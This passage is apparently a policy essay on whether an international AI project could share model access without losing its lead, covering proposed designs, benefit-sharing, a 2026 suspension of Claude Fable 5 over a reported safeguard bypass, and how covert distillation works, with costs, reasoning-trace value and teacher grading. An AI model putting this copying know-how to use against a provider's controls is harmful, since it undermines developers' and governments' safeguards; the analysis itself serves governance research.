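# Sharing access to a joint AI project's models without giving away its lead

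## The proposed joint project, its promise of access, and the argument against that promise

Several writers on AI policy have proposed that a single international body develop the world's most capable AI models while everyone else agrees to stop. This body ("the project") would answer to several governments and hold a monopoly, either by law or because nobody else could gather the resources to compete. Outsiders (states, companies and people that are not members) would receive benefits for following its rules, including, in some versions, the use of its models.

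One objection to this promise is that a state with access to a model can collect its answers and train its own model on them. If that works well enough to leave the copier only a few months behind, the promise would end the monopoly it was meant to protect.

### Models, weights, access and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it using software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's outputs on a huge body of examples are right more often. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with the file containing them and enough suitable chips can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards.

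Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is the most FLOP that anyone may use to train a model without permission.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. Ordinary users do this through a chat application, and programmers do it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Access, in this sense, means permission to send requests without possessing the model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) also lists publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer that sells access can limit requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Publishing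 the weights gives up this control permanently, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do this with their own models to get a small, cheap one that behaves much like a large, expensive one, but the two models need not have the same owner. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that researchers in an international safety project, working with models on loan from companies, might "clone the model via access to its outputs". A foreign ministry with a paid account would have much the same technical ability to do this.

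Capability leakage is how much access to a model helps an outsider build a comparable one. A follower is a developer that reaches each level of capability after the leader, partly by learning from the leader's models. The time between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it is the follower's lag, or equivalently the leader's lead.

### Two designs for the project

The stricter of two detailed designs is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition, which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making this consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would impose a moratorium on all other training runs above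 a compute threshold, and would require cloud-computing companies to block them. They suggested a threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which they expected to lower as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to build capable systems. They chose to limit compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper in favour of the same institution, argues that the global cap would let MAGIC study very powerful systems without having to race anyone.

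The consortium's sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments under strict non-disclosure agreements, and reviewers would vet research before it went to other researchers, including those in signatory countries.

Signatories would share the benefits in stages. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results first, such as medical discoveries from narrow systems, which MAGIC could share with each additional country at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if they proved safe enough, and member states might then deploy them and divide the profits. The plan does not promise anyone an API. Hausenloy and colleagues want many states to join the moratorium but few to take part in the research, and they think economic gains and greater safety are reason enough for a state to join without seeing inside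 the laboratory. A state that refused to sign would get none of these benefits, and signatories would deny it advanced AI chips, the designs for them and the equipment that makes them.

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is a more commercial scheme with more kinds of participant. He sets it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The scheme is named after Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to own and run a global satellite communications system. In an earlier Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar preferred Intelsat to the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because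 AGI would probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones.

The analogy is loose on how much technical information is shared, which matters for copying. A contributor to an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* observed that Intelsat involved sharing all of it. An AGI version could share only some, for instance by giving each founder an encrypted fragment of the weights. The 2026 note takes up that idea and divides the world into four tiers.

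| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus states essential to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 67% of the equity (52% for the United States alone) with votes to match; a share of profits; encrypted parts of the weights; kill switches for the project's data centres; the right to buy frontier chips |
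| Other members | Any other state or economic area that buys equity and accepts the rules, China and the EU included; companies worth more than $1 trillion | Up to 23% of the equity between them; a share of profits; votes, for states only; the right to buy frontier chips |
| Non-members in good standing | States that have verifiably not tried to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission and have not attacked members | Part of a reserved 10% of the equity; API access; trade in AI-related products; pledges that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty; a fair share of newly valuable resources |
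| All other states | States that fail those conditions | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

Members accept the compute threshold too, and may train above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC three years earlier, and the organisation could change it as algorithms improve.

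MacAskill's note describes the access offered to states in good standing in two different ways. His table of proposals lists "cheap restricted API access", but the draft treaty at the end does not promise a low price, and it lets these states purchase access only to models that the organisation has chosen to open. The project could therefore keep its best model to itself indefinitely without breaching the treaty. Deploying a model and determining whether a state is in good standing both count as major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could not make either decision alone. Good standing depends on the compute threshold and the absence of aggression, and neither condition covers training a model on the project's answers.

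Neither body exists. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, noted that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort and that no national government was publicly known to be. No group of governments has founded one since. Competing companies build the frontier models. They sell access to win customers and have no treaty to enforce, so evidence about copying has to come from a setting quite unlike the one in the proposals.

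### Why outsiders would get anything

In the note for Forethought, MacAskill argues, mainly on strategic grounds, that a monopoly should share access rather than shut everyone out. A state with nothing to gain from the project has little reason to leave it alone, and he worries most about states that could steal the weights or cut corners on safety to keep up. He wants these states to be better off under the arrangement, so that theft, espionage, racing and brinkmanship look like bad choices. He adds that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives, but he treats exclusion from AI trade and the benefits of good standing as two parts of the same enforcement mechanism.

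Other countries also have some leverage, at least before the project gets going. MacAskill says that if the United States went ahead alone, they could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip-making depends on, to supply China instead, or to start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared a total loss of power should someone else get it first.

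Dennis and colleagues explain how sharing might reduce the pressure to race. Being first with a new system brings large advantages, and developers who pursue them may accept more risk than is good for everybody. If the leader credibly commits to share the gains, losing the race does less harm to the other states. A state that is behind may then do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by continuing a race it will probably lose. Sharing can also encourage states to follow safety rules. All states may gain if everyone keeps common standards, yet each has some incentive to ignore them, and the prospect of losing shared benefits gives it a reason to comply. They compare this to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangerous ones. Two years earlier, Ho and colleagues had suggested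 the same exchange, which they called speculative, with states getting access to a joint body's safe technology in return for stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI.

Use of the models is one of several inducements. Bostrom, for example, would let foreign governments, including strategic rivals, buy shares and votes in an AGI company, which he hopes would make them less resentful and less inclined to race.

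Part of the objection already appears in the same literature. Dennis and colleagues, drawing on formal models of AI competition, caution that sharing particular technologies could narrow the gap between the leader and those behind it. A state that had no hope of winning might then think it had a chance and enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Ho and colleagues add a technical concern in a footnote, noting that widely deployed models may be hard to protect from imitation.

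### The argument in four premises

Put together and sharpened, these worries make an argument against the promise of access:

1. To win outsiders over, the project must offer them use of its models.
2. Whoever can use a model can train another on its answers, and some will.
3. The copy trails the original by months, not years.
4. A monopoly whose imitators trail by months fails in its purpose.

If all four premises hold, the project loses its monopoly whether or not it grants access. If it refuses, outsiders have no reason to cooperate, and some will race or steal. If it grants access, some of them will copy. The argument needs all four premises, which are quite different kinds of claims.

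The claim that the project *must* offer use of its models means that no package of other benefits, such as money, shares, medicines or security pledges, would be enough to keep outsiders from racing. This is stronger than saying that outsiders would like access or benefit from it. The proposals cannot settle the question by themselves, because they describe what to offer and not what a government would accept. They also differ on it. MacAskill puts API access in a bundle with four or five other things, while MAGIC's designers expect states to sign without any such promise.

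The claim about copying requires both the ability to copy and the intention to do so. A copier needs enough of the right answers, and also chips, engineers and a reasonably good model of its own to start from. Whether a state would choose to copy is a political question, since one in good standing might have a good deal to lose by secretly training a rival model. The word "some" matters because one competent rival ends a monopoly, even if a hundred other customers are honest. A single successful copier could also publish its weights and let everyone else catch up.

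The claim about months depends on when the lag is measured from. Lag runs from the day the leader reaches a capability, not from the day outsiders first get to use it, so any delay before release counts towards it. A determined rival might also reach the same capability through its own research, without ever using the project's models, and the lag it would then have is its independent lag. A lag of six months with access is a case against sharing only if the independent lag is longer. If a state would be six months behind anyway, access has done no harm, and withdrawing it would not help. If it would be five years behind on its own and access cuts this to six months, access has shortened the project's lead by four and a half years.

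A follower six months behind would constrain MacAskill's plan but defeat MAGIC, because the two designs need a monopoly for different purposes. In the note for Forethought, MacAskill asks for "at least a short-term monopoly" so that the developer can slow down during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply), favour the less dangerous uses of AI and ban the worst, and keep the weights secure more easily. He thinks that being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to keep advanced AI from existing anywhere else, and to stop its own work whenever it cannot show that the next step is safe, for as long as that takes.

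### Two readings of "necessarily"

People who press this objection may mean either of two things by it, and the evidence bears on them differently.

On the strong reading, access necessarily creates a follower, because the ability to use a model is enough to produce a rival to it, whoever the customer is and whatever the terms of sale. If so, no redesign could repair the promise. But a single counterexample would refute this claim. It could be an arrangement that gives outsiders real value from a model but no usable training material, or a customer with no means of training anything. A small state without a large stock of chips, for example, does not become a follower by buying access for its hospitals.

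The weaker reading is that access creates a follower in practice, because at least one of the outsiders that actually exist will copy successfully, given the chips and engineers they have and the safeguards a project could run without making its models useless. The example of the small state with its hospitals doesn't refute this. This reading depends on how many answers a copier needs, how often the project would notice someone collecting them, what the copier loses if it is noticed, and how far behind the copy ends up. If it is right, the project's designers could still restrict, delay or police access, though they would lose some of the goodwill that access was supposed to earn.

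The published warnings make only the weaker claim. Ho and colleagues write that imitation "may be difficult" to prevent, and Dennis and colleagues write that certain forms of sharing might make a race worse. The weaker claim would be bad enough for a government deciding whether to found such a project, because the project's monopoly could fail in practice even if another design could in theory have saved it.

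## Which benefits give outsiders something to copy

Whether the project must offer use of its models depends on what else it could offer and how much each option would help a state trying to catch up. Judging this requires a stricter definition of capability leakage, because the project could lose its lead in several other ways that look similar from outside.

### What counts as leakage

One way to measure capability leakage, an outsider's gain through access in its ability to build a comparable model, is by the time that access saves it:

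leakage = independent lag − lag with access

The saving may also show up as money or chips, if the outsider arrives on the same date at lower cost.

Theft of the weights is a different problem, because a thief takes the model itself and has no need to build one. A project with no customers would still have to guard against it. Misuse is also different, since someone who gets the model's help with a cyberattack does harm without creating a second model. Published ideas reach people who never had an account, so closing accounts would not stop them from spreading. Hausenloy and colleagues worry about this for MAGIC. Its scientists might find a way to get the same abilities out of a smaller system, and outsiders who read about the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

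An outsider with no account might buy logs of other people's conversations with the model. This is also leakage, because the outsider can train on those answers just as well as on answers to its own questions, so "through access" has to mean anybody's access. The project therefore can't be sure of stopping a state from copying its models by refusing to serve it, since that state may still get answers the project sent to someone else.

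A firm might instead have the model write its training code and debug its experiments. This is also leakage, because it helps the firm build its own model sooner, even though the firm copies no answers into a training set. It is hard to detect because the firm's requests look like any other programmer's. The time saved depends on how much AI research the model can do, so the problem grows as models improve. MacAskill's safeguard against automated AI research applies to members' large training runs. If the project's own model could do such research, a customer with an account could use that ability without a training run.

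A ministry that trains a small translation model on the project's answers is distilling, but little or nothing leaks because the result is not comparable to the project's model. Whether a model is comparable depends on what the monopoly is for. A small model that matched the project's at breaking into computers would be comparable in the respect that matters, even if it could do nothing else.

Copying by a member state falls outside the definition because a member is not an outsider. It could do just as much damage, and a member with frontier chips is better equipped to do it. But the project would run the same risk even if it gave outsiders nothing, so copying by members is a reason for caution about sharing a project among governments and has little bearing on the promise made to everyone else. If a member sells the model's answers to an outsider, however, the case is the same as that of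 the purchased logs.

### From money to weights

Dennis and colleagues, who work mostly at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide the benefits a leading state could share into three groups: resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; and a share of the financial proceeds. The table below lists downloadable weights separately from access because a supplier can't withdraw weights once it has shared them. It ranks the benefits by exposure, meaning how much each would help a recipient that had decided to become a follower. Money, chips and weights can't cause leakage as defined above, because they aren't access, but they can still help a recipient catch up.

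| Benefit | What the recipient can do with it | What a would-be follower gains |
|---|---|---|
| Money or equity | Buy whatever others will sell, whether or not it has to do with AI | Funds for chips and engineers |
| Finished goods and discoveries | Use a medicine, a material or a design | Almost nothing about the model |
| Applications that keep the model out of sight | Run a particular service, such as reading medical scans | Answers on one subject, in a fixed form |
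| Restricted API access | Build its own services within set limits | Answers to questions of its own choosing, but limited in number and range |
| Full API access | Build almost any software service | As many answers as it can pay for, and help with its own AI research |
| Computing power | Run existing models, adapt them or train new ones | The means to train a copy, but nothing to copy from |
| Weights | Run and alter the model without asking anyone | The model itself |

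Money comes first only because rules limit what it can buy. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to in-kind help because they can spend it on anything, including AI. They cite a forecast that the computing power for a single leading training run could cost up to $1 billion by 2027, which a large enough transfer would cover. Both designs for the project try to prevent this use of the money by restricting who can buy advanced chips.

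A medicine contains almost no information about the model that helped to design it. Discoveries that come as large sets of predictions are an exception. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for results like those of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If the project published millions of such predictions, anybody could train a protein model on them, though that model would be useful only for work on proteins.

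Applications expose a little more. A hospital that sends scans to a diagnostic service could collect the findings, but it would learn nothing about how the underlying model writes software or plans research. Dennis and colleagues recommend narrow applications in health care, farming and public services, which they say governments could support immediately at relatively low risk. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, advised the US government to support access to such applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power (CNAS 2025). The drawback for recipients is that somebody else decides which applications exist. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers, and local developers might pay more attention to regional diseases or crops.

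An API leaves that choice to the recipient and also lets the recipient choose the questions, which is what someone trying to copy the model wants. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other governments, lists ways to restrict access: serve a model one to three generations old, filter the answers, slow the service, monitor it, or keep the right to end it. The essay calls monitored access "benefit-sharing" because it leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged. It calls unmonitored access to the best models "power-sharing" because that shifts the balance. But Dennis and colleagues suspect that a service without the capabilities most relevant to national security would be of limited benefit to the states receiving it.

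Computing power could arguably go higher in the table. It carries none of the project's knowledge, and a provider that rents it out over the internet can cut off access, which it can't do with chips in someone else's building. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses directing computing power to particular countries for global equity, but notes the concern that international coordination becomes harder once many states have a lot of it. One compromise in *Sharing the AI Windfall* is to share computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones.

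The risk of sharing a benefit depends on what else the recipient has. Dennis and colleagues observe that the inputs to AI development are worth much less separately than together, since a country with chips and no engineers can do little with the chips. Copying a model likewise takes both its answers and chips. A project that supplied both would give a copier most of what it needs, even if each offer seemed tolerable by itself. Under MacAskill's scheme, non-member states in good standing get API access but not the right to buy frontier chips, which avoids the worst combination.

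An outsider given a model's weights already has the model, so it has nothing left to copy and its lag for that model is zero. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly downloadable models, warns that no one can contain such a model after release. The American government has treated both weights and computing power as strategic goods. Its "AI diffusion rule", issued in the last days of the Biden administration, regulated the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced weights in every country, with different terms for three groups of states. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule, a week before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration had already signalled that it meant to repeal it.

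### What the recipient keeps if it walks away

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) argues that benefit-sharing has to strengthen recipients and still be "robust to their defection", which is a useful test for all these offers. He worries that a state could take its share, leave the agreement and keep the assets. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits with other members, and use export controls to keep dangerous systems from states that stayed out. The plan does not call for a monopoly. Recipients would help to design the benefits and choose among them. The options would include subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them, dedicated capacity to run them, and cash.

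O'Keefe's examples of assets that a defector could take with it are computing power and weights. A supplier can end API access by closing the account, but the defector keeps every answer it has saved. If those answers are good enough to train on, they are much like a shared asset. They accumulate with each month of service, so the risk grows the longer the arrangement lasts.

Outsiders also keep any skills they learn. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution is fairly compatible with non-proliferation, since a government can spend a dividend on schools without learning anything about frontier models. Transferring skills is harder to reconcile with non-proliferation,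 because engineers who learn to adapt a large model for local use learn part of what it takes to train one. Yet a country can hardly build an AI industry without such engineers.

### Whether a package without access could be enough

Some proposals for restricting AI development don't promise access to the models. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit each party to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but its article on benefits doesn't mention use of the models. Medicines and money could satisfy that article, and could also satisfy MAGIC's plan, at least in its early stages.

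For many countries, help with infrastructure such as a power grid would be a better offer than API access to the models. Ho and colleagues argue that poorer populations face much more basic obstacles to benefiting from AI than lack of access, and that an international body would also have to help with education, infrastructure and local business. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, according to Dennis and colleagues, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of the population was online in 2023.

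But such a country was never likely to become a follower. The project most needs to win over the few states that could race against it, and these states have the engineers and industries to make good use of a frontier model. A cash payment would compensate their governments, but their companies would still have to compete with companies that had the model. Dennis and colleagues raise a related problem for poorer exporters, whose advantage in labour-intensive work could shrink as AI takes over that work.

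Promised cash would also have to be paid. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues expect that record to make governments sceptical of promises to share the proceeds of AI.

A broader objection is that states want capability they can rely on. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write that governments of the "Global Majority" (roughly, the countries outside the rich world) stress sovereignty and control over AI, whereas sharing "may mirror dependency". They suggest that India might use its large market to demand both frontier capabilities and the means to develop frontier systems at home.

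*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that ordinary benefits might not be enough for the United States to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China would have to worry that the United States would later break the agreement and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping. If the situation were tense enough, China might prefer to attack American data centres. The essay argues that such a bargain may require giving China a share of real power, such as some control over what the most advanced models do.

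These arguments count against offering only money and medicines, but they also count against API access. An account lets a state use a model on terms that somebody else can change. If a rival wants control, access alone won't secure its restraint, and adding access to the package may only increase the project's exposure. The claim that the project must offer access is therefore too strong for countries with more urgent needs, and it overestimates how much access would sway the countries most able to race. Access might still persuade states in between, which have the industry to use a frontier model but no serious prospect of building one.

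### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, soon after Anthropic, a leading American AI company, began offering the model to customers on 9 June. According to the Estonian outlet am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners.

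Three days later, an export control directive from the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, and said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

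Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not determine users' nationalities in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as a reversal of American policy, and Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

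The controls lasted eighteen days. A small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

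Allies took the interruption as a lesson about dependence. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers said Washington had a "kill switch" and the European Union needed its own AI. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, noted that the interruption had affected customers in both countries. He raised the question of technological sovereignty and, according to am.ee, pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

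The comparison with a joint project is only partial. Anthropic had no treaty with its foreign customers, and it answers to one government. A project run by several governments could vote on any cut-off, as MacAskill's would vote on whether a state is in good standing. But each founding member would also hold a kill switch, and outsiders would have to consider whether one of them might use it in a crisis, whatever the voting rules said.

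A monopoly would make losing access worse in one respect, because its customers would have nothing comparable to turn to. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still turn to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, or to its competitors.

The customers had also done nothing to cause the order, which covered all foreigners, including those who kept to the terms of use. A government that depended on the project's models for its hospitals or its tax system would want a backup in case access was interrupted, and the obvious backup is a model of its own. Narayan was discussing sovereignty rather than copying, but a national stock of chips helps with both. An unreliable promise of access can therefore give a state a new reason to copy the project's models after it signs.

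*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests ways to make such promises more believable. The supplier could build a record of keeping smaller promises, proceed in steps that either side can reverse, or put valuable resources in escrow that it would lose if it broke the agreement. According to the essay, these measures would probably stop working once a state's AI had made it so rich and secure that it could break its word without losing much.

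## How one model is trained on another's answers

A government that wanted such a backup could not make one from an account alone, because distillation improves a model that the copier already has. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described distillation as a common way to produce training data. She said it can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model, but it cannot produce the whole model.

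### From a list of questions to a trained student

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token across much of the public internet. Someone copying another model can mix that model's answers into the pretraining data, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, but most published experiments add them after pretraining.

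The copier begins by choosing prompts, since the student will mostly learn the subjects they cover. For mathematics and programming, it can take questions from public collections. Nobody has settled how many it needs. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists published sets ranging from 1,000 questions to 3.2 million solutions, and a model trained on the set of 1,000 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) suggests that students learn more from hard questions than from easy ones.

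The copier then sends the prompts to the teacher, often several times each, and saves the answers. The price of this step is unlikely to stop a government. CNAS cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model came to 6.4 billion tokens. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) lists the price of output from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, as $4.50 per million tokens. At that rate, 6.4 billion tokens would cost about $29,000. A frontier model costs more, but even at twenty times the price, the total would be under $600,000.

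Next, the copier can filter the answers by checking mathematical ones against known results, running programs to see if they work, and throwing out whatever is wrong or garbled. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with its own model, R1, in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the company had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to train six smaller models. Wrong answers can be useful too. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) describes a student that learned from 131,000 worked solutions, including failed ones that developers usually discard. The student scored 83.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, matching the score of DeepSeek's student of the same size.

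Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights so that the student assigns a high probability to the teacher's answer to each prompt. DeepSeek stopped at this step with its six models. A copier can go further with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The order of these two stages matters because reinforcement learning depends on occasional success. If a student fails all eight of its attempts at a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under common versions of the method. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers first increases the number of problems the student can sometimes solve.

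Training on another model's answers also spares the copier much of the search involved in reinforcement learning. *The Economist* reported in 2026 (in an article republished by the Hindustan Times) that American AI companies were using more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The copier gets the results of that search as text, and the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate it.

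### Matching probabilities and matching text

The owner of a teacher can train a student in a way that most outsiders cannot. To see the difference, write *c* for the context at some step, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the answer is already there. Let T(v | c) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v in that context, and S(v | c) the student's probability for the same token. The owner can make the student match the teacher's full distribution by minimising

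matching loss = Σᵥ T(v | c) · log [ T(v | c) / S(v | c) ]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the student gives low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability. Training adds it up over every step of every answer.

An outsider who has only the teacher's text minimises something simpler:

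text loss = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at step t, and cₜ is the context before it. Making this loss small is the same as making the teacher's text likely.

Suppose the teacher, partway through a sentence, gives the next word a 60% probability of being "because", a 30% probability of being "since", and the rest to other words. The owner can train the student to match all of these probabilities at once. An outsider sees only one word, perhaps "because", and would have to repeat the query many times to learn that "since" was a good alternative.

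Averaged over answers that the teacher generates, the text loss equals the matching loss plus a constant. This constant measures the randomness in the teacher's output and does not depend on the student, so both losses train the student towards the same result. With unlimited answers, the text alone would be enough. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

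Outsiders usually have only text to train on because that is what the service sends them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes distillation inside a company, which can use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, from covert distillation, which often can use only the teacher's outputs.

Access to probabilities also permits on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own attempt and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of it, so the student gets feedback on the mistakes it makes. In Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025), a model trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for one trained on answers the teacher had written in advance. Part of that gain may come from practising on the student's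 own attempts, so it is a rough guide to what an outsider without the probabilities misses. One drawback, according to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), is that the usual objective pushes the student to imitate the teacher unconditionally.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and corrections, and the final answer may be one number. A student that trains on the number alone learns only the answer to that problem, while the trace gives it an example of how to break a problem down, check a step and abandon a failed approach, which it can use on other problems.

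Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (weights) on output from R1, whose traces are open. They trained one copy on R1's final answers to 10,000 questions and the other on its full traces for the same questions. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, the model scored 28.3% before fine-tuning. The copy trained on final answers scored 21.6%, and the copy trained on full traces scored 43.7%.

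Records of an agent's actions should be valuable for similar reasons. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for instance by editing a program, running it, reading the error and trying again. The record shows how the agent found the fault, which can't be seen from the repaired program alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists agentic coding among the main targets of copying and says copiers want the whole task-solving behaviour as well as the reasoning. There is much less experimental evidence for agentic tasks than for mathematics.

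A teacher model can also grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A few lines of code can score arithmetic, but some tasks need a highly capable model to judge success. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every interconnected feature. A copier could ask the teacher to grade such attempts and use the grades as the student's reward. It could also ask for the reasons for each grade, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as another way to extract reasoning. Hiding the teacher's reasoning traces does not prevent this, because a grade is an ordinary answer.

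### From copying style to copying ability

In an early test of imitation, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the fine-tuned models competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little or none of the gap in ability on tasks that the training data did not cover well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

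That result dates from a time when the students were small, the base models were weak and the teacher's answers contained no long reasoning traces. All three have since changed. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the version trained on R1's answers, with no reinforcement learning, scored 72.6%.

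AIME has so few problems that single scores are unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that the same distilled model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 60% to 80% across repeated runs. But the average was near 71%, so the 25-point advantage in DeepSeek's comparison is too large for a lucky run to explain.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result with far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each one once, and kept the wrong answers along with the right ones. Fine-tuning on this set raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%, averaged over 32 runs. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3%, 41.9% and 50.6%.

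The training problems came from earlier years of the same competition, which probably helped. But the distilled model's score also rose from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The comparison leaves out what DeepSeek spent on making R1 able to answer the 920 problems. That would be a serious omission for a developer working alone, but avoiding that expense is the reason to copy another developer's model.

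Hu and colleagues also found that their student had picked up R1's frequent use of "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", words that the base model hardly used. But the student had learned more than R1's style, because when the researchers prevented it from producing those words, its performance fell but stayed comparable, and it reconsidered its approach in other ways.

*The Economist* reports another large gain, from a study in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

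A student model's performance also depends on which teacher's answers it trains on. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares students trained on three teachers' answers to the same questions. The students scored 84.3%, 79.4% and 70.9% on AIME 2024, with the one trained on R1's answers scoring lowest. An outsider that had to rely on an older or less suitable teacher might lose a good part of the benefit.

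### Training on reconstructed reasoning

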